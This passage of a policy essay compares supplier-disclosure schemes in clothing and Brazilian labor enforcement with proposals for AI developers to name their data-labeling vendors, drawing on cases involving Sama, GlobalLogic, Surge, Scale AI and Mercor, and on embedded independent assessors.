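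Nike was the first to give in, naming more than 700 factories in over 50 countries in April 2005. Hannah Jones, a Nike vice president, admitted in GreenBiz's *More Collaboration, Please* (2005) that the company had resisted this to protect competitive information, but she now thought the possible benefits to workers outweighed the risk. Codes of conduct and inspections had uncovered problems without fixing many of them, and one factory might have to satisfy half a dozen brands whose rules conflicted even on the height of a fire extinguisher. Brands that knew they shared a factory could share inspections and agree on how to fix problems.

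Levi Strauss published its list that October. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labor rights group, reported that Puma announced one the same month and that Timberland listed 160 factories in November.

Doorey interviewed senior executives at Nike and Levi Strauss about the results. Neither company had noticed any harm to its business, and both said that working with other brands had become easier. Nike later reported "no competitive disadvantage", according to 3BL Media's *Act of transparency pays dividends for shoe giant*. Doorey also showed that competitors could easily discover the factories' names without a list.

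Companies that had called their suppliers' names trade secrets could not point to any damage after publishing them, although the executives who decided to publish have a reason to say it went well. This weakens the similar argument from AI developers, but a labeling vendor's specialty can reveal more about future products than a shoe factory's address does.

Much of the change inside the two companies came before they published anything. Both invested heavily in inspecting factories to be ready for outsiders to see the names. *Labour Law as Vaccine* (Doorey, 2013) develops this into a general theory that a law requiring companies to name suppliers exposes them to a small risk of embarrassment, and that they respond by collecting information and making particular managers responsible for problems. *Who Made That?*, an earlier article by Doorey, compared three proposals for compulsory disclosure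 and concluded that the least ambitious one, publishing factory addresses, might do more good than giving shoppers and investors raw information about working conditions.

The theory requires only that companies worry about a union or journalist reading the list, even if shoppers never do. Doorey reports on his blog, The Law of Work, that Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian outdoor retailer, admitted it had first held back its list because unions and campaigners might use it to embarrass the company.

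But in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause found that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results at Nike's suppliers. Conditions improved considerably when Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and raise quality and efficiency.

### How far the lists reach

The practice spread slowly. *Follow the Thread*, a Human Rights Watch report also posted by its partner, the International Labor Rights Forum, names 29 clothing companies and retailers that published some supplier information by the end of 2016, and notes that the count is incomplete. To learn which other brands were buying from a factory, labor groups had to search for labels on the ground, which the report calls the "antithesis" of transparency.

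The report's backers promote the Transparency Pledge, a common standard for these lists. It asks a clothing company to publish each factory's name, address, parent company, products and approximate number of workers. By 2023, 52 percent of the 250 biggest fashion brands were publishing a list of their first-tier suppliers, mostly the factories that assemble the finished product.

Even a good supplier list can be incomplete or out of date. VF's *Factory List* covers all of the clothing group's first-tier factories but only about 80 percent of the second tier, measured by spending. VF updates the list every quarter because its suppliers change with the seasons. Another company that updates its list once a year could easily include factories it no longer uses. A company also cannot list a workshop that its supplier has secretly hired to finish an order.

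Open Supply Hub, a nonprofit, combines companies' supplier lists with other data into one public map. Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Supply Hub* (2025) gives the organization's own count of 307,000 production locations, and World Economic Forum's *Open Supply Hub* now puts the number above a million. But some of these locations come from satellite images, which don't show who buys from a factory. Open Supply Hub's *New Supply Chain Data in OS Hub* (2026) reports that about 3,730 locations had claimed their profiles by July 2026, less than half a percent of the more than one million locations. Only three of the companies that added data that month listed suppliers beyond the first tier.

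Labor groups use the lists. Maquila Solidarity Network (2026) publishes a guide to downloading them brand by brand, for people seeking remedies for workers. It is harder to show how many workers got a remedy because of a list. A successful complaint usually also depends on workers' testimony, a union or campaign group, and a buyer willing to act. Any of these might have been enough without the list once someone had found a brand's label on the factory floor.

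### Whether conditions improved in the factories

Companies that publish supplier lists may already treat suppliers better than companies that don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Nike and Levi Strauss, for example, improved their inspections before publishing their lists. Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this problem in *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* by studying Better Work, a factory inspection program connected with the International Labour Organization.

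Two Better Work assessors spend two days at a factory, checking documents and interviewing managers and workers. Between 2016 and 2018, the program opened a public website for Jordan, Vietnam, Indonesia, Nicaragua and Haiti that named factories and listed their violations of certain standards. Li and colleagues focused on 24 of these standards that were common to all five countries, including unlocked emergency exits, overtime pay and the minimum wage. They compared the change in compliance in those countries with the change in Bangladesh and Cambodia, using 5,330 inspections of 1,841 factories from 2015 to early 2020.

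The table gives the estimated gain in compliance, in percentage points, from two statistical methods.

| Type of standard | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Unpublished, on similar issues | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Unpublished, on unrelated issues | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Factories in the five countries violated about two of the 24 published standards on average. The estimated reduction across those standards is between 0.6 and 0.9 violations per factory, which is modest but useful if, for example, it means a fire exit is no longer locked.

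Factories didn't seem to neglect unpublished standards to look good on the published ones. The similar gains on both could also mean that something else was raising compliance in the five countries at the time, although Li and colleagues found that the two groups of countries followed similar trends beforehand. Cambodia is an imperfect comparison because it had its own disclosure website from 2014. When they instead counted Cambodia and Haiti as having disclosure throughout, the estimated gains were larger.

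Other studies of the program suggest that publicity helps but isn't the main reason factories comply. In Cambodia, Better Work's sister program stopped publishing factories' names alongside their violations for several years. Ang, Brown and colleagues found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that compliance then improved more slowly but didn't fall back to where it had started. *Public Disclosure in Vietnam* found that staying in the program had the strongest effect on a factory's compliance.

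These studies tested more than a supplier list, because Better Work published each factory's violations along with its name. Li and colleagues' findings on the lists that brands publish are less encouraging. They scored each factory's main buyer with a well-known index of fashion companies' transparency and found no sign that factories supplying more transparent brands complied better, or improved more after the website opened. They got a similar result using only the part of the index about tracing suppliers.

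That result has large caveats. The researchers knew the buyers' names for only one year. In 58 percent of the inspections, the index didn't cover the buyer or the data didn't identify it, and the researchers scored all of these as zero. Better Work was also already inspecting every factory in the study, so publishing a brand's list had less to add than it would at a factory nobody inspected. Still, there is better evidence for publishing what inspectors find at a named workplace than for publishing only its name. An AI developer that listed its vendors without any findings about them would be using the less proven approach.

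### Brazil's register of employers

The Brazilian labor ministry's list goes further than any of these. Since the early 2000s the ministry has published the names of employers that its inspectors caught keeping workers in "conditions analogous to slavery". Brazilians call the register the *lista suja*, or dirty list. The legal definition includes debt bondage, degrading conditions and exhausting hours as well as forced labor in the everyday sense.

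Inspectors often visit a workplace with federal police and prosecutors. MercoPress (2021) explains that an accused employer can defend itself before a panel and appeal. According to the US Department of Labor's *Example in Action*, the employer can also sign an agreement to pay all the wages it owes and prevent further abuse, and the ministry lists employers that refuse or break the agreement. An employer can therefore stay off the register by paying its workers, so the register ties naming to a remedy more directly than any brand's factory list does.

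A name stays on the register for two years. The ministry then removes it if the employer has paid its fines and passed an inspection. A listing isn't a criminal conviction, and Brazil's highest labor court described the register as a way to monitor employers and promote transparency, not as a penalty (Tribunal Superior do Trabalho, 2026).

On October 6, 2026, the ministry added 82 employers to the slave labor "dirty list" (*lista suja*), in cases involving 553 workers. NovoEste's *Governo inclui 82 empregadores na lista suja do trabalho escravo* (2026) reports that they were 54 individuals and 28 organizations, and that the most common activities were beef cattle and domestic service. Junqueira's *Governo de Rondônia e mais 81 entram para Lista Suja da escravidão* (2026) reports that the state government of Rondônia was among them.

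#### What banks and buyers did with the names

A labor inspector told Brasil de Fato that the government created the register to keep public money away from employers that used slave labor. Brazil's development bank, BNDES, can't legally finance them, and private banks came to treat a listing as a credit risk. More than 400 companies, together worth about 30 percent of Brazil's economy, joined a National Pact to cut ties with listed employers, according to Repórter Brasil, a nonprofit that investigates slave labor. Its founder, Leonardo Sakamoto, says the market reacts for "strictly business" reasons.

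Employers sued over the register. In late December 2014, one day before a scheduled update, the president of Brazil's Supreme Court suspended it at the request of Abrainc, an association of property developers, Congresso em Foco reported. Repórter Brasil and the organization behind the National Pact then used the country's freedom of information law to request the names of employers that had lost their administrative cases. They published the results in Repórter Brasil's *'Transparency List of Slave Labor' includes names of employers*.

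The suspension ended in 2016, but according to UNAM, President Michel Temer's government refused to publish the register until the Supreme Court forced it to in 2017. In 2020 the court upheld the register, rejecting Abrainc's argument that only a law, not a ministry's decision, could create one. Teixeira (2020) reports that some large companies had meanwhile gone to court to keep their names off it.

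In *Brazil's Dirty List*, Rosa calls these attempts to suppress the register perhaps the strongest evidence that it works. They show that employers fear it, but not that workers are better off, and Rosa also notes that inspectors rescued more than 3,190 people in 2023.

#### How listed ranchers kept selling

Evidence from cattle ranching is more direct, and discouraging. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Modern slavery contaminates global supply chains for Brazilian beef and leather* (2025) describes a study that matched 121 listed ranchers to records of cattle movements in four Amazon states from 2011 to 2022. Four large meatpackers had promised in 2009 not to buy from anyone on the register. Listed ranchers got around this by selling to slaughterhouses outside the agreement, or to ranches with clean records that passed the animals on to the big four. They sold a similar volume to these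 intermediaries as they had previously sold to the big meatpackers.

According to interviews, this detour cost 1 to 14 percent of the finished animal's value. Within six months of leaving the register, the ranchers were selling as they had before.

The meatpackers seem to have kept their promise in a narrow sense. JBS, one of the largest, told Repórter Brasil that it blocks all listed producers (*New cases reinforce link between slave labor and major Brazilian meatpackers*). But the companies fully monitor only the last ranch before slaughter, and an animal may be born, raised and fattened on three different ranches. Brandão, Rausch and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in the state of Pará.

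The Wisconsin study measured where the cattle went, not how ranchers treated their workers, so fear of the register may still have prevented some abuse. Cattle may also be unusually easy to launder. A construction company that depends on state bank loans can't as easily get someone else to borrow for it. *Assessing Mechanisms to Hold Corporations Accountable for Severe Labor Exploitation*, a project at Stanford's Human Trafficking Data Lab, is examining listed companies' share prices, court records and ownership networks, which could show whether corporations avoid the consequences as easily as ranchers do.

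### What made a name useful

The Wisconsin researchers could follow listed ranchers only because the register and the cattle records both identified the seller. Clothing factories were often harder to match, because one company might spell a factory's name differently from another or list a parent company instead. Open Supply Hub gives each site a permanent number, and the Social & Labor Convergence Program (SLCP), which runs a shared factory assessment, has matched more than 8,000 factories to these numbers. SLCP says people no longer have to check by hand whether two names refer to the same supplier.

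This problem is worse in labeling. Scale AI's labelers have worked under the names Remotasks and Outlier, so they might not recognize the company if a list gave only the name on the developer's contract. The list would also need the names used for recruiting, and an ID number for each platform that stayed the same when the platform changed its name. Even then, a vendor with a bad reputation could sell its labels through one with a better reputation, as the ranchers did with their cattle.

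Someone near the workplace also has to use the published name. In Brazil, labor inspectors do the first and hardest part, which is visiting the ranch. The register had 114 names in January 2021 and, according to *Dirty List, Transparency and Confronting Contemporary Slave Work*, 473 in October 2023. Such changes can reflect the number of cases inspectors complete as well as employers' behavior. In the Better Work countries, factories that had already been in the news improved more on the published standards once the website opened, but less on unrelated, unpublished ones, perhaps because they moved staff and money to the problems reporters could see.

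Li and colleagues found no clear additional gain at factories with a union, although the estimate for published standards was positive. They don't conclude that unions are unimportant, because some unions in the study couldn't operate freely. Unions in Indonesia and Cambodia have asked for a larger role in the disclosure program. If they could add violations that a two-day inspection had missed, managers would have a reason to negotiate with them before anything appeared online.

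The buyer matters too, because it controls the orders. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) studied a buyer that privately graded its suppliers. Failing grades improved factories only when the buyer's purchasing department threatened to stop ordering from those that didn't comply. With that threat, a failing grade raised compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Some brand owners have less of this power. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Companies and Brands Research Tools* (2025) warns that the growth of brand management companies, such as Authentic Brands Group, could make it harder to get remedies for workers. It gives the same warning about factory closures in Central America, because the employer may no longer exist even if workers have its correct name.

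The threats in Amengual and Distelhorst's study had more effect on long-term suppliers, which had more future orders to lose. A small labeling contract may last only six weeks, so a developer that wants its vendor to fix a pay problem in week five has little to threaten it with unless the vendor hopes for another contract.

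## What followed when AI labeling firms were named, and who could use the names

Journalists, unions and lawyers have linked several labeling vendors to particular AI developers, usually without the developers' help. These cases are closer to what a naming law would do than the naming of clothing factories or cattle ranches is. But the public often also learned about pay, contract prices and the rules that labelers worked under, so a list of vendor names alone would probably have had less effect.

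### Sama's work for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. TIME revealed the arrangement 14 months later in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The article reported that about three dozen workers had read and labeled accounts of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which it added to ChatGPT. The labels weren't preference data, because nobody compared two answers, but the workers' judgments affected what ChatGPT would say.

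OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to payslips and interviews. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. BigDATAwire quotes a separate defense in which Sama said it paid more than double Kenya's minimum wage. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally, and OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling. Readers could judge that reply because Perrigo had obtained the contract price and the payslips, which a vendor list does not include.

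Sama had ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early and long before TIME published the story. Sama says it did so because OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some in illegal categories, which OpenAI calls a miscommunication. But four employees said their managers told them it was because TIME had just published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work, though both explanations may be true.

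Publicity probably did help end a labeling contract, although it concerned a different client. When the contract ended, most of the workers moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, which had made up some 29 percent of a junior labeler's combined basic pay and bonus. Others lost their jobs. When managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the workers answered that the job was how they provided for their families. In January 2023 Sama gave up the rest of its work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million Facebook contract, and about 200 more people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

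Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so OpenAI still had the workers' judgments after the contract ended. The TIME story didn't make OpenAI more open about its vendors, and the company still named none when Stanford scored its transparency in 2025.

Perrigo reported that a Sama labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Knowing that Sama employed the labeler doesn't help anyone find out who settled the question or how.

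Some Kenyan data workers later formed a Data Labelers Association, as Silva notes, and others went to court. When a client like Meta responds to such a suit by pointing to its vendor, both companies' names are already known, and the workers need evidence of how much control the client had over their work.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Many of the people who rate Google's AI products work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. In February 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint against GlobalLogic with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to organize. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had barred about 1,800 workers from discussing wages in its online social forums (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). The union also accused the company of firing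 Ricardo Levario, who had circulated a union survey about pay. Google said the workers were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

The union knew the client, had contacts among the staff and could complain to an agency, so it already had most of what a vendor list is supposed to provide. But the agency had limited power to help. It had ruled that Alphabet controlled contract staff for Google Help and YouTube Music closely enough to count as their employer too, but Alphabet refused to negotiate with them and challenged the rulings in federal court. President Trump had fired two of the agency's top appointees a month before the GlobalLogic complaint. Even if the union won, the agency could order back pay and reinstatement but not punitive damages.

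Varsha Bansal published more details that September in a Guardian investigation. Casilli (2025) reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", most of whom worked in the United States. One rater's time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

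Another rater compared pairs of answers, as in ordinary preference labeling, and marked any violations of the guidelines. A second rater judged the same case, and if the two disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. She said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the rating. Any disagreement rate that Google calculated after those meetings would be close to zero, so Google would have to use the ratings from before the meetings for the rate to be informative to outsiders.

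In April 2025 the raters also received new guidelines on hate speech, harassment, explicit material and violence. A model no longer committed a safety violation if it repeated such content after a user had typed it. Rachael Sawyer, a rater in Texas, said the model had previously not been allowed to produce racial slurs at all. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added an exception for cases where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. Google may see the new guidelines as a clarification rather than the loosening its raters saw. Outsiders would need dated copies of the old and new guidelines to decide who is right.

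Publicity doesn't seem to have reversed another change, Google's decision to stop letting raters skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. TechCrunch revealed the decision in December 2024, in a report that Android Authority summarizes. Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Nine months later, a super rater told Bansal he had recently had to check answers about astrophysics and math, though he knew nothing about either. The damage would be limited if Google gave less weight to ratings with such notes.

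The public knows the vendor, the pay and some of the rules, but not how much these raters' judgments affect Gemini's behavior. Google told Bansal that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the raters mostly test Gemini instead of training it. But "directly" leaves open the possibility that engineers use the ratings to decide what to change.

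By the time of the investigation, GlobalLogic's rating workforce had shrunk to roughly 1,500. The layoffs had begun at the start of the year, so the investigation can't have caused them. Silva cites reports that GlobalLogic fired workers after they complained about pay and conditions. None of these accounts includes a raise like the one Appen's raters won.

### Surge's rules for work on Claude

In 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge AI's gig workers were supposed to use or avoid while helping refine Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 120 approved sites and over 50 banned ones. The approved sites included Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and the banned ones included Stanford, Reddit, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

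Copyright is a more likely explanation for the bans than a view about which sources to trust, but it doesn't explain the whole list. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar were approved, and all three told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their material.

Anthropic said it was not involved in making Surge's spreadsheet and had not known it existed, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. This exposes a gap in the usual proposals for disclosure, because the list would still have been missing if Anthropic had published every instruction it gave Surge. Stanford's index would also have missed it, since it covers only what the developer told the vendor.

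Inc. magazine separately found a set of Surge's safety guidelines, which Futurism summarizes. Under them, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but it may tell a harmless joke about them. It shouldn't answer a question about how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how people avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. Reasonable people could disagree about these rules, so readers can learn more about a model's values from the examples than from Surge's name.

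Surge said the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". Its age is hard to reconcile with a last update in July 2024, only a year before Inc. found it. It may have been used only for internal research, in which case the guidelines might never have applied to any client's model, but the file doesn't include a record of who used it.

Surge restricted access to its project files soon after Business Insider asked about them. These accounts don't mention any other change, including any effect on the workers or Claude.

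### What lawsuits have won

Labelers have had more success in court than in the press, at least on pay. Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement in *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a class action over claims that it treated employees as independent contractors, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. That is about 1.4 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, which was $870 million according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

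Other cases are newer or less advanced. Gazetteer SF reports that a former Scale employee sued Scale and HireArt, its contracting firm, in May 2025, on the same day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale. A complaint against Surge later that month described its annotators as working on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

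Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April 2026, after a data breach that spring exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the results with clients. Mercor strongly disputes these claims in a response published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

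The workers in these cases didn't need a developer to publish a list of its vendors. They generally know which firm pays them, and wage law applies to that firm. A list would help more if they wanted to pursue the client, or if several intermediaries each said another was the employer. Even then, a case might produce little public evidence. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a Texas federal judge to send a misclassification suit to private arbitration. Silva also cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that a platform Google used made its workers waive their right to collective legal action.

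The suits are about pay, employment status and privacy. None of these reports describes a claim about which answers the labelers had to prefer.

### Why Scale lost its customers

Developers can drop a vendor quickly when they want to, as Google did in June 2025, when Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI put Google's secrets at risk. Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. Sources told Reuters that within days Google was talking to Scale's rivals about taking over much of the work. Two of the sources said the structure of labeling contracts made a fast exit possible. Microsoft and xAI were also backing away from Scale.

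The Meta deal was only one reason. Google had already spent more than a year trying to spread its work among more vendors. In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, Metz (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had started winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialized expertise. Only days earlier, its chief financial officer had said OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

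Scale's rivals benefited from this. The head of Handshake, which recruits experts with doctorates, said demand had tripled overnight. A month later, Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told Silva that no evidence links Meta's investment to the earnings or opportunities of Scale's contributors.

Secrecy also interrupted Meta's own work with Mercor. After the 2026 breach, Meta paused its Mercor projects indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Claw Times reported that contractors on the Meta projects could not log billable hours and received no direct explanation. By July, Mercor had lost Meta's business.

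No leading AI developer is publicly known to have left a labeling vendor because of how the vendor treated its workers or what those workers judged to be harmful. The nearest example is zeroG, a Lufthansa subsidiary that was a customer of Sama. Perrigo reports that after TIME's Facebook story, zeroG wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and later ended the relationship. Companies rarely explain why they leave a supplier, so there may be cases that are not public.

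Still, Google could start moving $200 million of work within a week, so a developer of that size could hardly claim to have no power over a vendor that underpays people. Leaving is usually the wrong way to use that power. The Sama workers lost income when their project ended, and the people at Scale and Mercor who lost jobs or hours had done nothing wrong. Labelers would gain more from a client that stayed and paid enough for the vendor to raise wages.

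### Who would read a register

Unions and workers' lawyers are the most likely to read a public register of vendors, but some already know the vendors' names. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who provide AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better pay. A register would be more useful to someone in Kenya or the Philippines who knows their project only by a code name, if it listed code names.

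Regulators could use the names to choose which firms to inspect. Whether they would depends on the agency's priorities, and the American agencies in these cases have not reliably supported labelers. Inspectors elsewhere could visit an office like Sama's in Nairobi, but they would have a harder time inspecting a platform whose labelers all work from home.

Business customers may have influence out of proportion to their number. zeroG evidently cared about being publicly linked to Sama, though it first responded by hiding the connection. Silva suggests that governments use public procurement to press companies for transparency. A ministry about to buy thousands of chatbot subscriptions could ask which firms labeled the data, and a developer might find that harder to ignore than a researcher's email.

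Researchers who knew a vendor's name could hire the same vendor and ask its labelers to compare answers to, say, the question about withholding rent. This would give outsiders a rough idea of how that workforce judges questions that bear on the model's values. The vendor might assign different people, though, and the developer might have given its labelers instructions that the researchers hadn't seen. It would also be expensive if the vendor insisted on a contract of the usual size. Still, of all the uses of a vendor's name, this one comes closest to holding someone accountable for the judgments.

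### Whether anyone could audit the vendors

The smelter audits worked as well as they did because buyers shared a few hundred smelters. Labeling looks manageable by that standard. On Silva's map of 30 vendors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a combined 48 vendor relationships. The three companies would need 48 audits if each inspected its own vendors, but 30 at most if they shared a program.

But the 30 keep changing. Crunchbase, a business database, lists almost 500 firms in data collection and labeling. A labeling vendor is easier to start than a smelter because it needs only a website and some recruiters, not furnaces. Mercor started in 2023, and in 2025 its annualized revenue grew from $100 million to $500 million in about six months. An auditor who finished a careful round of inspections in early 2025 could easily have left out one of the most important vendors of 2026.

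Labels are easier to trace than minerals, which lose the traces of their origin in the smelter. A labeling platform can store the account, the time and the version of the instructions with every judgment. A developer could require its vendors to attach this information to each weekly batch, so tracing a label back to a workforce depends mostly on the terms of the contract.

Working conditions have at least the beginnings of a standard. Fairwork assesses vendors through desk research, worker interviews and surveys, and interviews with managers. Only one of the four vendors it has assessed protects freedom of association. The Partnership on AI offers similar guidance for clients. But vendors don't have to meet either standard to get work from a developer, so neither serves the purpose of a smelter's certificate.

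Some clients already investigate their suppliers but don't publish much of what they find. Google says it audits its suppliers. Microsoft assessed the human rights impact of its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. Publishing the results for each vendor would reveal more than a list of names, and the client would already have paid for the work.

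An equivalent certificate for judgments is hard to imagine. An auditor can check whether labelers followed the instructions, how often they disagreed and whether they had the expertise a task required. But an auditor has no special competence to decide whether a chatbot should discuss withholding rent.

### How quickly a list would go out of date

Suppose a developer hires one specialist vendor after another, each on a six-week contract. It would use about nine in a year, but an annual list of its current vendors would show only one. An accurate list would have to include every firm the developer paid during the year, with dates.

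The two kinds of accountability also require information from different periods. A union wants to know who works for a developer now, while a person studying a model's values needs to know who labeled the data for that model, perhaps years earlier and through a vendor the developer has since dropped. Appen's raters worked on the model that became Gemini, but a list of the vendors Google used after that contract ended would not include Appen. A register could serve both purposes if it kept old entries and linked each one to a model.

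Each layer of subcontracting makes errors more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that three firms stand between the developer and some of its labelers, and that each passes on correct details for 90 percent of the workers below it. The developer would end up with correct details for about 73 percent of those labelers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each firm managed only 70 percent, the figure would be 34 percent. Real errors would probably be worst where working conditions are worst, because a firm that underpays people has a reason to keep them off the list. To reduce these errors, a developer could refuse to pay for labels from subcontractors that the vendor hadn't identified. It could also publish the share of its labels that it had traced to the workers' actual employer.

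AI developers may move some labeling away from outside vendors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many developers want to hire labelers in-house because it keeps their data secure. A register limited to outside vendors would then list fewer firms and cover less of the work.

### Four ways to disclose

A public list is only one possible design. The comparison below assumes that the developer follows the rules honestly.

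| Design | For working conditions | For the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of vendors | Connects a workplace with a client, but gives no pay or hours | Lets researchers test the same workforce and notice shared vendors |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Useful if the agency investigates complaints | Little, unless the agency also oversees how models behave |
| Published instructions and workforce statistics | Allows comparisons of pay, but outsiders can't check them without names | Shows which rules labelers followed and who they were |
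| Access for independent assessors | Little, unless they can question vendors and workers | Lets someone compare the developer's claims with its records |

A confidential filing avoids most of the trade-secret objections and could still help a worker who doesn't know the client. If developers filed their project code names, a labeler owed money for work on "Pillbox Bratwurst" could report the name to the agency, which could contact the developer without making the relationship public. But the scheme depends entirely on the agency. When the Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, workers could still sue. If the names had been only in a confidential file, a union or journalist would have had little information to work with.

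Publishing the labeling instructions would be the most useful form of disclosure for anyone interested in a model's values, but the GlobalLogic and Surge cases suggest three conditions. Each version needs a date, so that readers can see when a rule about slurs, for example, changed. The developer also has to collect and publish the rules its vendors write themselves. And it should state whether labelers may skip questions they don't understand, because their credentials mean less if they rate answers outside their field, as when lawyers rate chemotherapy advice.

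Publishing the instructions could also help workers show that a developer controls their work. The labor board's earlier rulings against Alphabet depended on how much control the company had over contract staff, and detailed rules and time limits from a client would be evidence of such control. A developer's lawyers might therefore resist publishing the instructions even if they contained no trade secrets.

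#### What an embedded assessor could check

Independent assessors can see material that a company won't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It tried to note wherever its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. When announcing the review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report much as the updated review anticipated.

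Developers have since given assessors more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope of each assessment, and OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask for a delay.

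These arrangements grew out of concern about dangerous AI systems, so their scope would have to be expanded to include labeling. The work would be fairly simple. An assessor could draw 1,000 preference records at random and find out which vendor supplied each one, which instructions applied, how many people judged it and whether the developer discarded any dissenting labels. If 20 percent of the sampled records came from human labelers and the rest from AI, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The assessor could publish the totals without naming a vendor or quoting a prompt. For accountability over judgments, this may be the best compromise between what outsiders want to know and what developers are willing to disclose.

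It would do less for the workers, because METR's staff can read Anthropic's files, but those don't include a vendor's payroll. The same problem could affect the judgments. If Anthropic really didn't know about Surge's list of banned websites, an assessor who looked only at Anthropic's records would not have found it either. To find such a list, an assessor would need the right to request documents from vendors and talk to labelers in private, and the labelers would need permission to answer despite their nondisclosure agreements.
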